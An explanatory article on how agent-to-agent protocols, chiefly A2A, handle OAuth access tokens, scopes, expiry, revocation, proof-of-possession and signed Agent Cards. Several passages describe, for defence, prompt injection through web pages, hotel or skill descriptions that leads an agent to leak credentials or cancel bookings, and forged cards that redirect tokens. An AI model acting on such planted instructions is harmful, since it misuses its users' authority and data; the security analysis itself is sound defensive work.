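# How agent-to-agent protocols handle access tokens

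## Access tokens, scopes and agents that call other agents

Agent-to-agent protocols are rules that let one AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, find another agent, send it work and collect the result. The main one is Agent2Agent (A2A). Before the second agent does anything, it needs to check who sent the request and on whose authority. The first agent usually proves this by attaching an access token, a credential with a limited lifetime, to every request. These tokens come from OAuth 2.0, a web standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2012. Anyone who has let an app read their online calendar has probably used OAuth.

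Agent-to-tool protocols connect an agent to tools such as a calendar or a database, which typically run one defined operation per call and return the result. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Agent-to-agent protocols connect an agent to another agent, which plans the work itself and may take hours, ask questions or bring in further agents.

### Why the agent carries a token

Suppose a user asks an assistant agent to book a trip to Lisbon. The assistant cannot reserve flights or hotel rooms itself, so it calls a booking agent run by another company, where the user already has an account and a stored card. The assistant is the client agent, which delegates the task, and the booking agent is the remote agent, which carries it out. The remote agent must verify that the user authorized the request.

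Giving the assistant the user's account password would be a crude solution, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems it would cause. The assistant would have to store the password, typically in readable form. It would have access to everything the account allows, including old trips and the stored card, with no end date. The user could shut it out only by changing the password, which would also shut out every other program that used it. A break-in at the assistant's company would expose the password and all the data it protects.

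An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or message that an agent's language model reads, and get the model to hand over any secrets it can see (prompt injection). *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft with contributors from OpenAI, AWS and Okta, therefore bars the model from seeing any credentials, including tokens and passwords. The ordinary software around the model has to hold them and attach them to requests.

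### OAuth 2.0 step by step

OAuth involves four parties. The user, or "resource owner" in Hardt's terms, has the account. The client is the program that requests access, here the assistant. The authorisation server checks who the user is, asks for approval and issues tokens. The protected service (Hardt's "resource server"), here the booking agent, holds what the client requests and accepts tokens in return for it. As Kasselman and colleagues point out, an agent can act as the client or as the protected service. Many will do both at once, as the booking agent does when it serves the assistant and is itself a client of an airline.

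In the version of the flow meant for a user who is present to approve, the steps are these:

1. The assistant sends the user's browser to the authorisation server. The link contains the assistant's identifier, the permissions it wants and a return address.
2. The user logs in at the authorisation server and approves or refuses the request. The assistant never sees the password.
3. If the user approves, the authorisation server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorisation code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
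4. The assistant sends the code straight to the authorisation server and proves its own identity, for instance with a private key.
5. The authorisation server checks both and replies with an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token.
6. The assistant attaches the access token to its request to the booking agent, which checks the token and starts work.
7. When the access token expires, the assistant sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token. The user need not be there.

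The browser carries a code instead of the tokens because browsers leak data, for example through their histories, and a thief can do little with a code without also being able to pass as the assistant. An agent that works on its own behalf, such as in a nightly batch job with no user, can skip the first three steps and obtain a token with only its own credentials.

Access tokens and refresh tokens differ mainly in where the client sends them. The client sends the access token to the protected service with every request, so it passes through many machines. It sends the refresh token only to the authorisation server, and only to get new access tokens with the same permissions or fewer. Because the client can replace access tokens this way, they can be short-lived. The one in Hardt's sample reply lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour.

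### Scope, audience, expiry and revocation

A scope is a label for what a token permits, such as `trips:book`. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) states that each authorisation server defines its own scopes and that no central registry of them exists. One company's `trips:book` might therefore cover a single reservation, while another's might include cancelling every trip in the account. The authorisation server may grant less than the client asked for, but must then tell the client. If a token's scope is too small for a request, the service refuses it with an `insufficient_scope` error. Developers therefore have a reason to ask for a broad scope at the start, to avoid refusals halfway through a job.

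The audience is the service the authorisation server issued the token for, and only that service should accept it. Without that restriction, a dishonest hotel that received a token from the assistant could use it at the booking agent. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting each token to one service or, where that is not feasible, to a small set.

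Expiry is the moment after which the token no longer works. Revocation means cancelling it earlier.

Many authorisation servers issue access tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which consist of a header, a set of named values, or claims, and a signature. Bertocci (2021), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, sets out which claims belong in one. Decoded, a token for the Lisbon trip might look like this:

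```
Header
{ "typ": "at+jwt", "alg": "RS256", "kid": "key-7" }

Claims
{
  "iss": "https://login.booking.example/",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "client_id": "assistant-agent",
  "aud": "https://agent.booking.example/",
  "scope": "trips:search trips:book",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "jti": "a91f03"
}
```

Here `iss` is the authorisation server, `sub` the user, `client_id` the assistant and `aud` the booking agent. `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 300 seconds apart, so this token is valid for five minutes. The last claim is a unique identifier. The authorisation server uses its private key to compute the signature, which the example omits, from the header and claims. Changing the expiry time or adding a scope makes the signature invalid.

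The booking agent can check all this by itself. Under Bertocci's rules, it compares the issuer and audience with the values it expects, verifies the signature with the authorisation server's published key, and confirms that the token has not expired, perhaps allowing a few minutes for differences between clocks. It does not check whether the token's lifetime is reasonable. Bertocci's sample token lasts about 245 days, presumably because the numbers were only illustrative, but a service that followed the rules exactly would accept it on day 244.

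Checking tokens locally is fast but makes revocation hard. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines an address at the authorisation server where a client can report that it no longer needs a token. The request invalidates that token and, where applicable, others based on the same approval. But a booking agent that checks only a token's signature and expiry time can't tell that it has been revoked. According to its documentation, the open-source authorisation server AuthHero accepts requests to revoke an access token and returns a success code, but does nothing, because it keeps no record of access tokens. To cut off a user, an operator has to revoke the session or the refresh token and wait for the access tokens to expire.

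Alternatively, the service can query the authorisation server about the token's current state, which OAuth documents call introspection. Revocation then takes effect at the next query, but the queries add traffic and the service depends on the authorisation server being up. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), still a draft, proposes a single request by which a security tool could have all of one user's tokens revoked after an incident. Even if an authorisation server complied with the request, services that check tokens locally could still accept the revoked tokens.

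### Bearer tokens and sender-constrained tokens

What an attacker can do with a stolen token depends mostly on whether it is a bearer token. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares it to cash. If the Lisbon token is a bearer token and turns up in a log file, anyone who reads the file can use it to book trips until it expires.

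A sender-constrained token works only together with a private key that its rightful user holds. There are two established ways to do this, DPoP and mutual TLS. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies the first. The client creates a public and a private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public one. With every request, the client sends a small signed proof that covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the token. The service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token, and it rejects a proof made for a different address. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes the second way, which uses the encrypted connection itself. Normally only the server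 presents a certificate when a connection opens, but with mutual TLS the client presents one too and proves that it holds the matching private key. The token contains a hash of the client's certificate in a claim named `cnf`, and the service rejects the token if it arrives over a connection with a different certificate.

The choice between them depends partly on how the network is set up. Kasselman and colleagues observe that proxies and load balancers often end one encrypted connection and open another, so the client's certificate may not reach the service behind them. A DPoP proof can pass through because it is in a request header. The standards also differ somewhat on which protections to rely on. Lodderstedt and colleagues want tokens to be both audience-restricted and sender-constrained, whereas Fett and colleagues report that audience restriction has proved "prohibitively cumbersome"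 for many deployments and regard sender-constraining as the stronger defence against a service that misuses the tokens it receives. According to Flanagan, the IETF's OAuth working group took up a proposal in September 2026 for another kind of proof, based on standardised signatures over HTTP messages.

Neither method helps if the thief takes the key along with the token, or runs code inside the client, where the key can be used for signing. Fett and colleagues treat the second case as out of scope because DPoP has no feasible defence against it. An agent that acts on planted instructions poses much the same problem, because the rightful sender makes the request with a valid proof.

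### How long a stolen token stays useful

For a bearer token, expiry is often the only thing that ends a theft. Let the token's lifetime be L, and let a thief get hold of it at a moment t that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and L. The time left is L − t, and its average is

(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2.

A one-day token therefore stays usable for an average of 12 hours after the theft, a one-hour token for 30 minutes and a five-minute token for 2.5 minutes. Jones and Hardt advise a lifetime of one hour or less. The leeway a service allows for clock differences matters more when lifetimes are short. If the service accepts tokens for two minutes after they expire, the average for a five-minute token rises from 2.5 minutes to 4.5.

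Real thefts do not always happen at random moments. If an attacker searches last month's logs, any five-minute tokens there will have expired, but tokens that last 245 days may still work. An attacker with lasting access to the client can take each token as it arrives, use it for nearly all of its lifetime L and then take the next. Two and a half minutes is also plenty of time for a script with a specific target. Short lifetimes also add work for the client, which has to fetch 96 five-minute tokens in a row to complete an eight-hour task.

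A client uses its refresh token to get new access tokens, so if a thief steals the refresh token, most of the gain from short lifetimes disappears. If access tokens last five minutes and the refresh token lasts 30 days, the same formula gives the thief 15 days on average during which the authorisation server will keep issuing new access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent everything the user granted to the client, while a single access token may cover only part of it.

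A client that can keep a secret has to prove its identity when it uses a refresh token, so a stolen token alone is not enough, though a thief who has broken into the client's server may well find the client's credentials there too. For clients that cannot keep a secret, such as an app on a phone, Lodderstedt and colleagues require either a sender-constrained refresh token or rotation. With rotation, each use of a refresh token produces a new one and cancels the old. Rotation detects theft only if both the thief and the real client try to refresh, because one of them will then present a cancelled token. The authorisation server cannot tell which one is the thief, so it revokes the current token and the real client has to ask the user for approval again. If an agent has finished its task and never refreshes again, the thief can keep refreshing until the refresh token expires or someone revokes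 it.

A broad scope can also undo the benefit of a short expiry, because it lets a thief do more before the token expires. With `trips:search`, a thief can look up flights to Lisbon for two and a half minutes. With a token that allows access to every customer's file, that may be enough time to copy a large part of the database. Even a moderately narrow token usually permits more than the task requires. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. This works because the token covers a type of transaction, not the particular one the user wanted.

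### The confused deputy

An attacker can misuse a service's authority without stealing its token, by tricking the service into acting for them. A service tricked this way is called a confused deputy. Suppose the booking agent holds an airline token that lets it change any reservation it has made. A stranger with their own valid account asks the agent to move a flight and gives the reference number of the Lisbon trip. If the agent doesn't check whose reservation that is, it sends the request to the airline with its own token. The airline moves the flight because the request comes from a known partner with a genuine token. The token's signature and audience are correct, it hasn't expired, and a DPoP proof would also have been valid.

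The airline could have caught the error if the request had identified the person for whom the booking agent was acting. Kasselman and colleagues say that the token should name the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, and that the service must consider both when deciding whether to allow the request. To get the user's name to the airline, the booking agent should go to the authorisation server and trade the token that came with the user's request for a new one meant for the airline, a procedure called token exchange. Forwarding the original token is easy but bad practice. Kasselman and colleagues call it an anti-pattern when tools do it, because each forwarding adds a place from which the credential can leak. The airline should refuse a forwarded token anyway, because that token's audience is the booking agent.

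A deputy is easier to confuse when it uses a language model. A conventional booking service mixes up two customers' reservations when a programmer has forgotten a check, but an agent might do it because a hotel's description contained an instruction to do so. Hiding credentials from the model prevents it from giving the token away, but the software around the model will still attach the token to whatever call the model makes. A narrow scope or a check at the airline then limits the damage.

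## The A2A specification: declaring skills and running tasks

Google announced A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0, the first stable release, came out in March 2026. A patch, 1.0.1, followed in May, but agents ignore patch numbers when they negotiate which version to use. Ghumare (2026) reduces the protocol to four objects in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. The Agent Card describes an agent and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work, messages are what the two agents send each other about it, and an artifact is what the task produces, such as a booking confirmation.

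The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, meaning that the client agent cannot see its tools, memory or language model. Before the client sends any work, it knows little about the remote agent beyond what the Agent Card contains.

### An Agent Card with three skills

The booking agent from the Lisbon example would publish its card at `https://agent.booking.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The path is the same for every A2A agent, though a client can also get cards from a registry or from its own configuration. With the fields that the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines for version 1.0, the card might look like this:

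```
{
  "name": "Booking Agent",
  "description": "Finds, books and cancels flights and hotel rooms.",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://agent.booking.example/a2a/rest",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0" },
    { "url": "https://agent.booking.example/a2a/rpc",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": {
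    "streaming": true,
    "pushNotifications": true,
    "extendedAgentCard": true
  },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "bookingLogin": { "oauth2SecurityScheme": { "flows": {
      "authorizationCode": {
        "authorizationUrl": "https://login.booking.example/authorize",
        "tokenUrl": "https://login.booking.example/token",
        "pkceRequired": true,
        "scopes": {
          "trips:search": "Look up flights and rooms",
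          "trips:book": "Reserve and pay",
          "trips:cancel": "Cancel a reservation"
        }
      }
    } } }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [{ "bookingLogin": ["trips:search"] }],
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "search-trips", "name": "Search trips",
      "description": "Finds flights and rooms for given dates.",
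      "tags": ["travel", "search"],
      "securityRequirements": [{ "bookingLogin": ["trips:search"] }] },
    { "id": "book-trip", "name": "Book a trip",
      "description": "Reserves and pays with the stored card.",
      "tags": ["travel", "booking"],
      "securityRequirements": [{ "bookingLogin": ["trips:book"] }] },
    { "id": "cancel-trip", "name": "Cancel a trip",
      "description": "Cancels a reservation and requests a refund.",
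      "tags": ["travel", "cancellation"],
      "securityRequirements": [{ "bookingLogin": ["trips:cancel"] }] }
  ],
  "signatures": [{ "protected": "eyJhbGci...", "signature": "QFdkNL..." }]
}
```

The entries in `supportedInterfaces` are in order of preference, and the assistant uses the first one it supports. Each entry gives an address, a protocol version and a binding, which is one of several ways to encode the same operations (JSON-RPC, gRPC, or plain HTTP with JSON). `capabilities` lists optional features, here live updates, notifications and an extended card. An agent must return an error for any request that uses one of these features if it has not declared it.

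`securitySchemes` lists the ways in which a client can authenticate. Version 1.0 allows five kinds:

- **API key:** a fixed secret string. The card gives its name and whether it belongs in a header, a cookie or the web address.
- **HTTP authentication:** one of the standard HTTP schemes, such as Basic (a username and password) or Bearer.
- **OAuth 2.0:** the addresses of the authorisation server, the flows it supports and the scopes it offers.
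- **OpenID Connect:** a login standard built on OAuth. The card gives an address where the client can find the provider's details.
- **Mutual TLS:** the client presents a certificate when the connection opens.

The OAuth entry has the most detail. Besides the authorisation code flow, a card can offer a flow for agents that act on their own behalf and another in which the user approves on a second device. The format still includes two older flows, marked as deprecated. The `pkceRequired` field refers to PKCE, an OAuth extension that makes a stolen authorisation code useless to anyone except the client that started the login. None of the five schemes has a field for how long a token should last.

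`securityRequirements` names the schemes and scopes a client needs. It appears once for the whole agent and can appear again in each skill. The specification does not state whether a skill's requirements add to the agent's or replace them. A2A borrows its security schemes from OpenAPI, a standard for describing web services, in which the specific entry replaces the general one. If A2A follows the same rule, a token with only `trips:cancel` would be enough to cancel a trip. The token would also need the agent-wide `trips:search` scope if the requirements are cumulative.

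The name of the field is a trap as well. The specification's field definitions have `securityRequirements`, but its own sample card has `security`, the name from earlier versions. Clients should ignore fields they do not recognise, so if a developer copies the sample, a strict version 1.0 client will find no security requirement on the card. (The card above combines the new name with the sample's notation for scopes.)

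If `extendedAgentCard` is set to true, an authenticated client can request a fuller card, with more skills, rate limits or settings for that customer. The booking company could leave `cancel-trip` out of the public card and show it only to partner companies. This would hide the skill but not block it, because clients ask for work in free text. Anyone with a valid token can ask the agent to cancel a trip, even if their card doesn't list that skill.

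### What a signature on the card proves

An attacker who can alter the card before it reaches the assistant can replace the booking agent's address with their own. The assistant will then send its requests, including the tokens, to the attacker. If these are bearer tokens, the attacker can use them at the real booking agent. Ghumare uses the term "shadowing" for copying a trusted card and changing only the address, a case that the security company Palo Alto Networks has described.

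A signature lets the client detect the change. To sign the card, the booking company takes these steps:

1. It removes the `signatures` field, which cannot sign itself, along with optional fields that nobody set.
2. It rewrites the rest in a canonical form, which sorts the field names, strips the spaces and line breaks, and writes numbers and text in one fixed way.
3. It creates a header that names the signing algorithm and the key (`kid`), and may add an address where clients can fetch the public key (`jku`).
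4. It encodes the header and the card as plain characters, joins them with a full stop and signs the result with its private key.
5. It adds the encoded header and the signature to the card.

The result is a JSON Web Signature, the format that also protects the tokens in the first section. The second step is necessary because programs can write the same JSON differently. `{"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true}` and `{"pushNotifications":true,"streaming":true}` mean the same thing but consist of different bytes, so a signature over one would fail on the other. Canonicalization converts both to the latter form. The assistant repeats the first two steps on the card it received and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if even one character of the address has changed.

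A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact card. Whether that holder is the booking company depends on where the assistant got the public key. An attacker can copy the card, change the address, sign it with their own key and set `jku` to a server they run. If the assistant fetches whatever key the header points to, the forged card passes, because the specification's verification steps don't require the key's address to belong to the provider named on the card. A client can avoid this by keeping its own list of trusted keys, which the specification permits but does not require. The card also has no expiry date, so an old version with a retired address still verifies as long as the client accepts the key.

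The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) advertises signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare says instead that signing protects the card's integrity, and that the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. Ghumare's description seems better, since a key identifies an organisation only to a client that already knows whose key it is.

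Even when checked with the right key, the signature does not show that the card is accurate. The booking company writes its own skill descriptions, and nobody has to test them before it signs. The signature would be just as valid if the `cancel-trip` skill cancelled the wrong reservation half the time, or if the agent kept a copy of every itinerary. A dishonest publisher can also use the descriptions for prompt injection, because they usually end up in the input of the client's language model. The signature would then confirm only who wrote the injected instructions.

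Signing an Agent Card is optional for the publisher, and checking the signature is recommended but not required for the client. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which companies connect to models and agents, and its documentation, *A2A Agent Card*, marks all the signature fields as unsupported. Ghumare advises developers who have time for only one security measure to start with client-side verification.

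### One task from request to result

Once the assistant has read the card and obtained a token from the authorisation server, it sends the request with an operation called SendMessage. Over plain HTTP it looks like this:

```
POST /a2a/rest/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: agent.booking.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGci...

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
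    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Book two seats to Lisbon for 12 March,
                         600 euros at most." }]
  },
  "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true }
}
```

For a simple question the booking agent may reply with a single message and be done. Otherwise it creates a task, gives it an identifier and returns it to the assistant. Only the agent can assign task identifiers. From then on the task is always in one of nine states, whose full names all begin with `TASK_STATE_`:

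| State | Meaning | In the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | The agent has acknowledged the task | The assistant receives the identifier |
| `WORKING` | The agent is processing it | The agent compares flights |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | The agent needs more information | Only a 6 a.m. flight fits the budget; is that all right? |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | The agent needs a further credential or approval | The airline wants the user's consent |
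| `COMPLETED` | The task ended successfully | The confirmation is ready |
| `FAILED` | The task ended with an error | The airline's system is down |
| `CANCELED` | The task ended before completion | The user changed their mind |
| `REJECTED` | The agent declined the task | The agent does not book that airline |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | The state is unknown | None |

Suppose the agent accepts the task, starts work and finds that only the early flight costs less than 600 euros. It moves the task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and attaches its question. The assistant answers with another SendMessage that includes the task's identifier, and the task returns to `WORKING`. When the airline confirms, the agent adds the confirmation as an artifact and sets the state to `COMPLETED`. The states `COMPLETED`, `FAILED`, `CANCELED` and `REJECTED` are final, and the agent must refuse any later message to the same task. If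 the user then wants to add a hotel, the assistant has to start a new task, which it can link to the old one with a shared context identifier.

Without the `returnImmediately` setting, SendMessage keeps the connection open until the task ends or pauses, so the setting matters for slow tasks. Ghumare suspects that this default causes many gateway timeouts in agent calls. The specification is inconsistent, because its description of SendMessage also requires the operation to return immediately.

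The assistant can follow a running task in three ways. The first is polling, where it calls GetTask at intervals. This works from behind almost any firewall, but an assistant that polls an eight-hour task every 30 seconds makes 960 requests, each with a token attached. The second is streaming, where the assistant keeps a connection open and the agent sends each change as it happens. The assistant can start a task this way with SendStreamingMessage or join a running one with SubscribeToTask. When it joins a running task, the agent first sends the task's current state so that the assistant doesn't miss a change. If the connection drops, some status messages may be lost, which is one reason results belong in artifacts.

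The third way is a webhook, a web address where the assistant receives notifications. The agent sends a request to that address whenever the task changes, using a credential that the assistant supplied for this purpose. The agent must attempt each delivery at least once and may deliver the same notification twice, so the assistant must handle duplicates.

CancelTask asks the agent to stop a task but does not guarantee that it will. Neither canceling nor completing a task affects the token, so if the assistant's token is valid for a day and the booking takes four minutes, the token still works for the rest of the day. ListTasks returns the tasks that the client may see, up to 100 per page, and can include their artifacts. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 introduced ListTasks, and a client that has lost its task identifiers can now use it to recover its work. ListTasks also lets a thief do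 more with a stolen token. If the booking agent gives each user access to all of their own tasks, the token for the Lisbon trip may also retrieve the confirmations of every earlier trip.

### Where the token travels

In the request above, the token is in the `Authorization` header, and the message below it contains no identity information. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, an official guide from 2025, calls this rule "No In-Payload Identity". The client gets its token outside A2A, for example through the OAuth steps in the first section, and attaches it to every request, including requests to poll or cancel a task. Over gRPC, the token goes into the call's metadata, which gRPC sends as HTTP/2 headers.

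This separation helps keep tokens away from language models. The booking agent's model reads the message, and the agent may store it in the task's history, where other programs can retrieve it. Ordinary software can check and remove the header first. This makes it fairly easy for the receiving side to follow Kasselman and colleagues' rule that the model must never see credentials.

Clients are supposed to send all credentials in headers or metadata, but the API key scheme also lets an agent ask for the key in the URL's query string. Servers and proxies routinely log full URLs, so a key sent this way is likely to end up in several logs. Extensions can also let agents exchange additional credentials inside messages during a task, separate from the token that authenticates the request.

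A header also identifies the caller for only one connection. A2A messages have no standard field for the user who started the task, so an airline's agent has to get that user's identity from the token the booking agent obtains for the airline, or from a custom addition.

### What a server must check and what it may decide

Version 1.0 requires agents to encrypt their connections in production. A server must authenticate every incoming request and check authorisation on every operation, including those that only read a task or change its notifications. Knowing a task's identifier should never be enough to gain access. If a client without access to the Lisbon task requests it, the booking agent must return the same "not found" error as for a task that does not exist, since a different answer would reveal that the task exists. The server must also check authorisation before running any database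 query that could leak such information.

Each agent's developer chooses the criteria the server uses to check access. The specification suggests that access may depend on the user, their role, their project or their organisation. A booking agent would comply whether it let the assistant see only the tasks the assistant had created or every task of everyone in the user's company.

The A2A specification neither requires nor recommends a lifetime for access tokens, although it recommends a timeout of 10 to 30 seconds for webhook calls and limits a page of tasks to 100. It advises developers to rotate credentials "periodically" and to have some way of revoking them. A server would conform whether it accepted tokens valid for a year or only those valid for five minutes. The authorisation server, which A2A does not govern, sets the lifetime.

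Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* version 0.2.1, from May 2025, instructed servers to "implement the principle of least privilege", which means granting only the permissions a job needs. The authorisation section of version 1.0 no longer contains that sentence. Removing it probably changed little in practice, because it was general advice with no method for deciding what a job needs.

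A2A servers must authenticate every request, but the card's `securitySchemes` field is optional, and the JavaScript sample in Ghumare's guide starts a server with a setting named `noAuthentication`. That setting is normal for a demonstration on a developer's own machine, but developers have to remember to change it before deploying the server.

### Skills with scopes, requests without skills

The booking agent's card assigns a scope to each skill, but nothing in the protocol stops a client whose token has only `trips:search` from cancelling. Neither a SendMessage request nor the message inside it has a field that specifies the skill. The request contains the message, its configuration, free-form metadata and a routing label for servers that host several agents. The message contains identifiers, a role, its content, metadata, extensions and references to other tasks.

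The booking agent therefore has to infer from the text which skill the request needs, usually with a language model. "Book two seats to Lisbon" is easy to match to a skill, but "Sort out my trip, the conference has moved to April" might involve all three, and the agent may work for an hour before finding that it needs to cancel something. The server cannot compare the token's scopes with the skill's requirements when the request arrives, because the agent has not yet determined which skills it will use.

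The official texts promise somewhat more than this. Google's guide suggests that OAuth scopes could give a client access to some skills and not others. Version 0.2.1 even suggested that servers base their decisions on the requested skill, "as identified by AgentSkill.id", but its message format had no place for that identifier either. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for the protocol's data types, is more modest and describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept". Ghumare lists semantics for skills among the things A2A still lacks: a skill consists of a name, tags and examples, and matching a task to one takes a model call or the developer's own routing table. LiteLLM's support table marks the skill's `securityRequirements` field as unsupported, so at least one gateway does not handle the declaration.

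The designers left requests open because they wanted agents to collaborate in "their natural, unstructured modalities" and did not want to limit an agent to being a tool (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). If each request had to name one skill, the assistant would have to break the changed trip into a search, a cancellation and a booking, which is the planning it delegated to the booking agent.

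A mandatory skill field would also protect less than it appears to. An assistant could name `search-trips` in the field and write "cancel my reservation" in the text. The server would still have to stop its own model from cancelling anything, and if it can do that, it doesn't need the field.

Checking the scope immediately before the action is more reliable. Before the booking agent's software sends a seat cancellation to the airline, it can check the request's token for `trips:cancel` and refuse if the scope is missing. This works regardless of how the user phrased the request or how the model interpreted it, even if the model followed instructions planted in a hotel description. However, each developer has to build this check, and the assistant cannot tell from the card whether they did.

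A company could instead publish three agents with one skill each, at three addresses. An ordinary gateway could then enforce the scopes, because each address would correspond to one skill. The assistant would have to coordinate the three agents, so this suits separate jobs better than trips that change halfway through. The company could also use A2A's extension mechanism to add a skill field and require clients to support it, but the field would work only with clients that have implemented the extension.

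The gap also gives the assistant more reason to request broad scopes, because it does not know which skills the booking agent will end up using. A token with all three scopes is the most likely to get the job done, but it also gives a thief the most access if it is stolen.

### From version 0.2.1 to the Agentic AI Foundation

Several of the security fields are recent. The table compares version 0.2.1, the early release from Google, with version 1.0:

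| | 0.2.1 (May 2025) | 1.0 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the card | `/.well-known/agent.json` | `/.well-known/agent-card.json` |
| Ways to connect | One address, JSON-RPC only | Ordered list; JSON-RPC, gRPC or HTTP with JSON |
| Security schemes | Four | Five, with mutual TLS |
| Security requirements | For the whole agent | For the agent and for each skill |
| Card signatures | None | Optional, with exact rules |
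| Recommended encryption | TLS 1.2 or later | TLS 1.3 or later |
| Name of a state | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |

Google Cloud introduced gRPC and signed cards with version 0.3 in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and verify the signatures. The states `REJECTED` and `AUTH_REQUIRED` already existed in 0.2.1 under lower-case names, although Ghumare counts them among the new states in 1.0. Version 1.0 also changed the format of messages, so a program written for 0.3 needs a compatibility layer to read them. The JavaScript software kit reached 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification, and companies will probably run both versions for a while.

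Two of the protocol's maintainers said at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026) in Amsterdam that they had deliberately put maturity ahead of reinvention in version 1.0. The security changes fit that description, because they added ways to declare and verify things but kept authentication outside the protocol.

In June 2025 Google transferred the A2A specification to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as Google's partners in the new project, which the Linux Foundation (2025) announced the same day. IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August. In December the Linux Foundation (2025) set up the Agentic AI Foundation for similar projects, starting with MCP, goose (a coding agent) and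 AGENTS.md (a format for instructions to coding agents).

A2A joined them on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the move takes A2A from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio and puts it alongside MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that the more than 150 supporting organisations, many of them direct competitors, will only stay together if none of them controls the protocol. A stricter rule on tokens would now presumably need broad agreement among companies whose authorisation servers have different defaults. It would also affect a lot of software, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps.

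### Why the designers reused web security

A2A uses existing standards for identity and permissions instead of defining its own system. Google's guide explains that companies already have login systems, gateways, monitoring and staff who know how to run them, so an agent that behaves like any other web application can use all of these. Surapaneni and colleagues made existing standards one of the protocol's five design principles and promised authentication on a par with OpenAPI's. The choice was also easier because a client sees nothing of an agent's inner workings, which puts it in much the same position as a browser talking to a website.

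Reusing OAuth was sensible because it has had more than a decade of attacks and corrections, and a new scheme would have had to go through the same process. A bank that wants to try A2A can keep its authorisation server, and its gateway can reject a bad token before the request reaches a model.

This drawback arises because agents differ from the services these tools were built for. A conventional booking service has separate addresses for searching, booking and cancelling. OpenAPI attaches a security requirement to each, so a gateway can use the address to determine which scope to require. A2A uses the same format for security requirements but sends all three kinds of request to one address, `message:send`. The gateway can still authenticate the assistant, limit its rate of requests and log each call. But it cannot distinguish a search from a cancellation without interpreting the text, so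 enforcing separate scopes depends on checks inside the agent.

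## The holiday-booking critique: tokens that last too long and permit too much

In May 2025, a month after Google announced A2A, three computer scientists in Israel argued that the protocol was not safe enough for payment details and identity documents. They said it did not limit how long tokens last, allowed scopes that were too broad, did not require strong proof that a customer had approved a payment, and had no step for user consent. They proposed seven changes and illustrated them with a holiday booking. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025), by the same three researchers, repeated the criticisms that November in a comparison of three protocols, in which A2A came last.

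### The same holiday before and after

The user in the example wants an agent to plan a holiday and pay for it. The agent needs the calendar to find free dates and a payment token to book the hotel, the flight and a taxi. Without the proposed changes, the payment token is valid for hours or days, and the agent can read the whole calendar. The agent may finish the booking in ten minutes, but anyone who finds the token in a log that evening can still spend money with it. The calendar access is a problem even if nobody steals anything, because the agent sees every doctor's appointment when it only needs to know which dates are free.

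With the changes, the agent can see only the user's availability. Louck and colleagues give `read:calendar:availability` as an example of such a narrow scope. The user then sees a $1,000 hotel, a $500 flight and a $50 taxi in one list, approves them together and confirms with a second factor such as a fingerprint. The payment token expires after five minutes. Card and passport details go directly from the user to the company that needs them, so the agents never handle them.

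The five-minute limit mainly protects the payment token, which would be useless to anyone who found it in a log that evening. It does little to protect the calendar, because a program can copy a year of appointments in a few seconds. Nearly all of the calendar's protection comes from the token's narrow scope.

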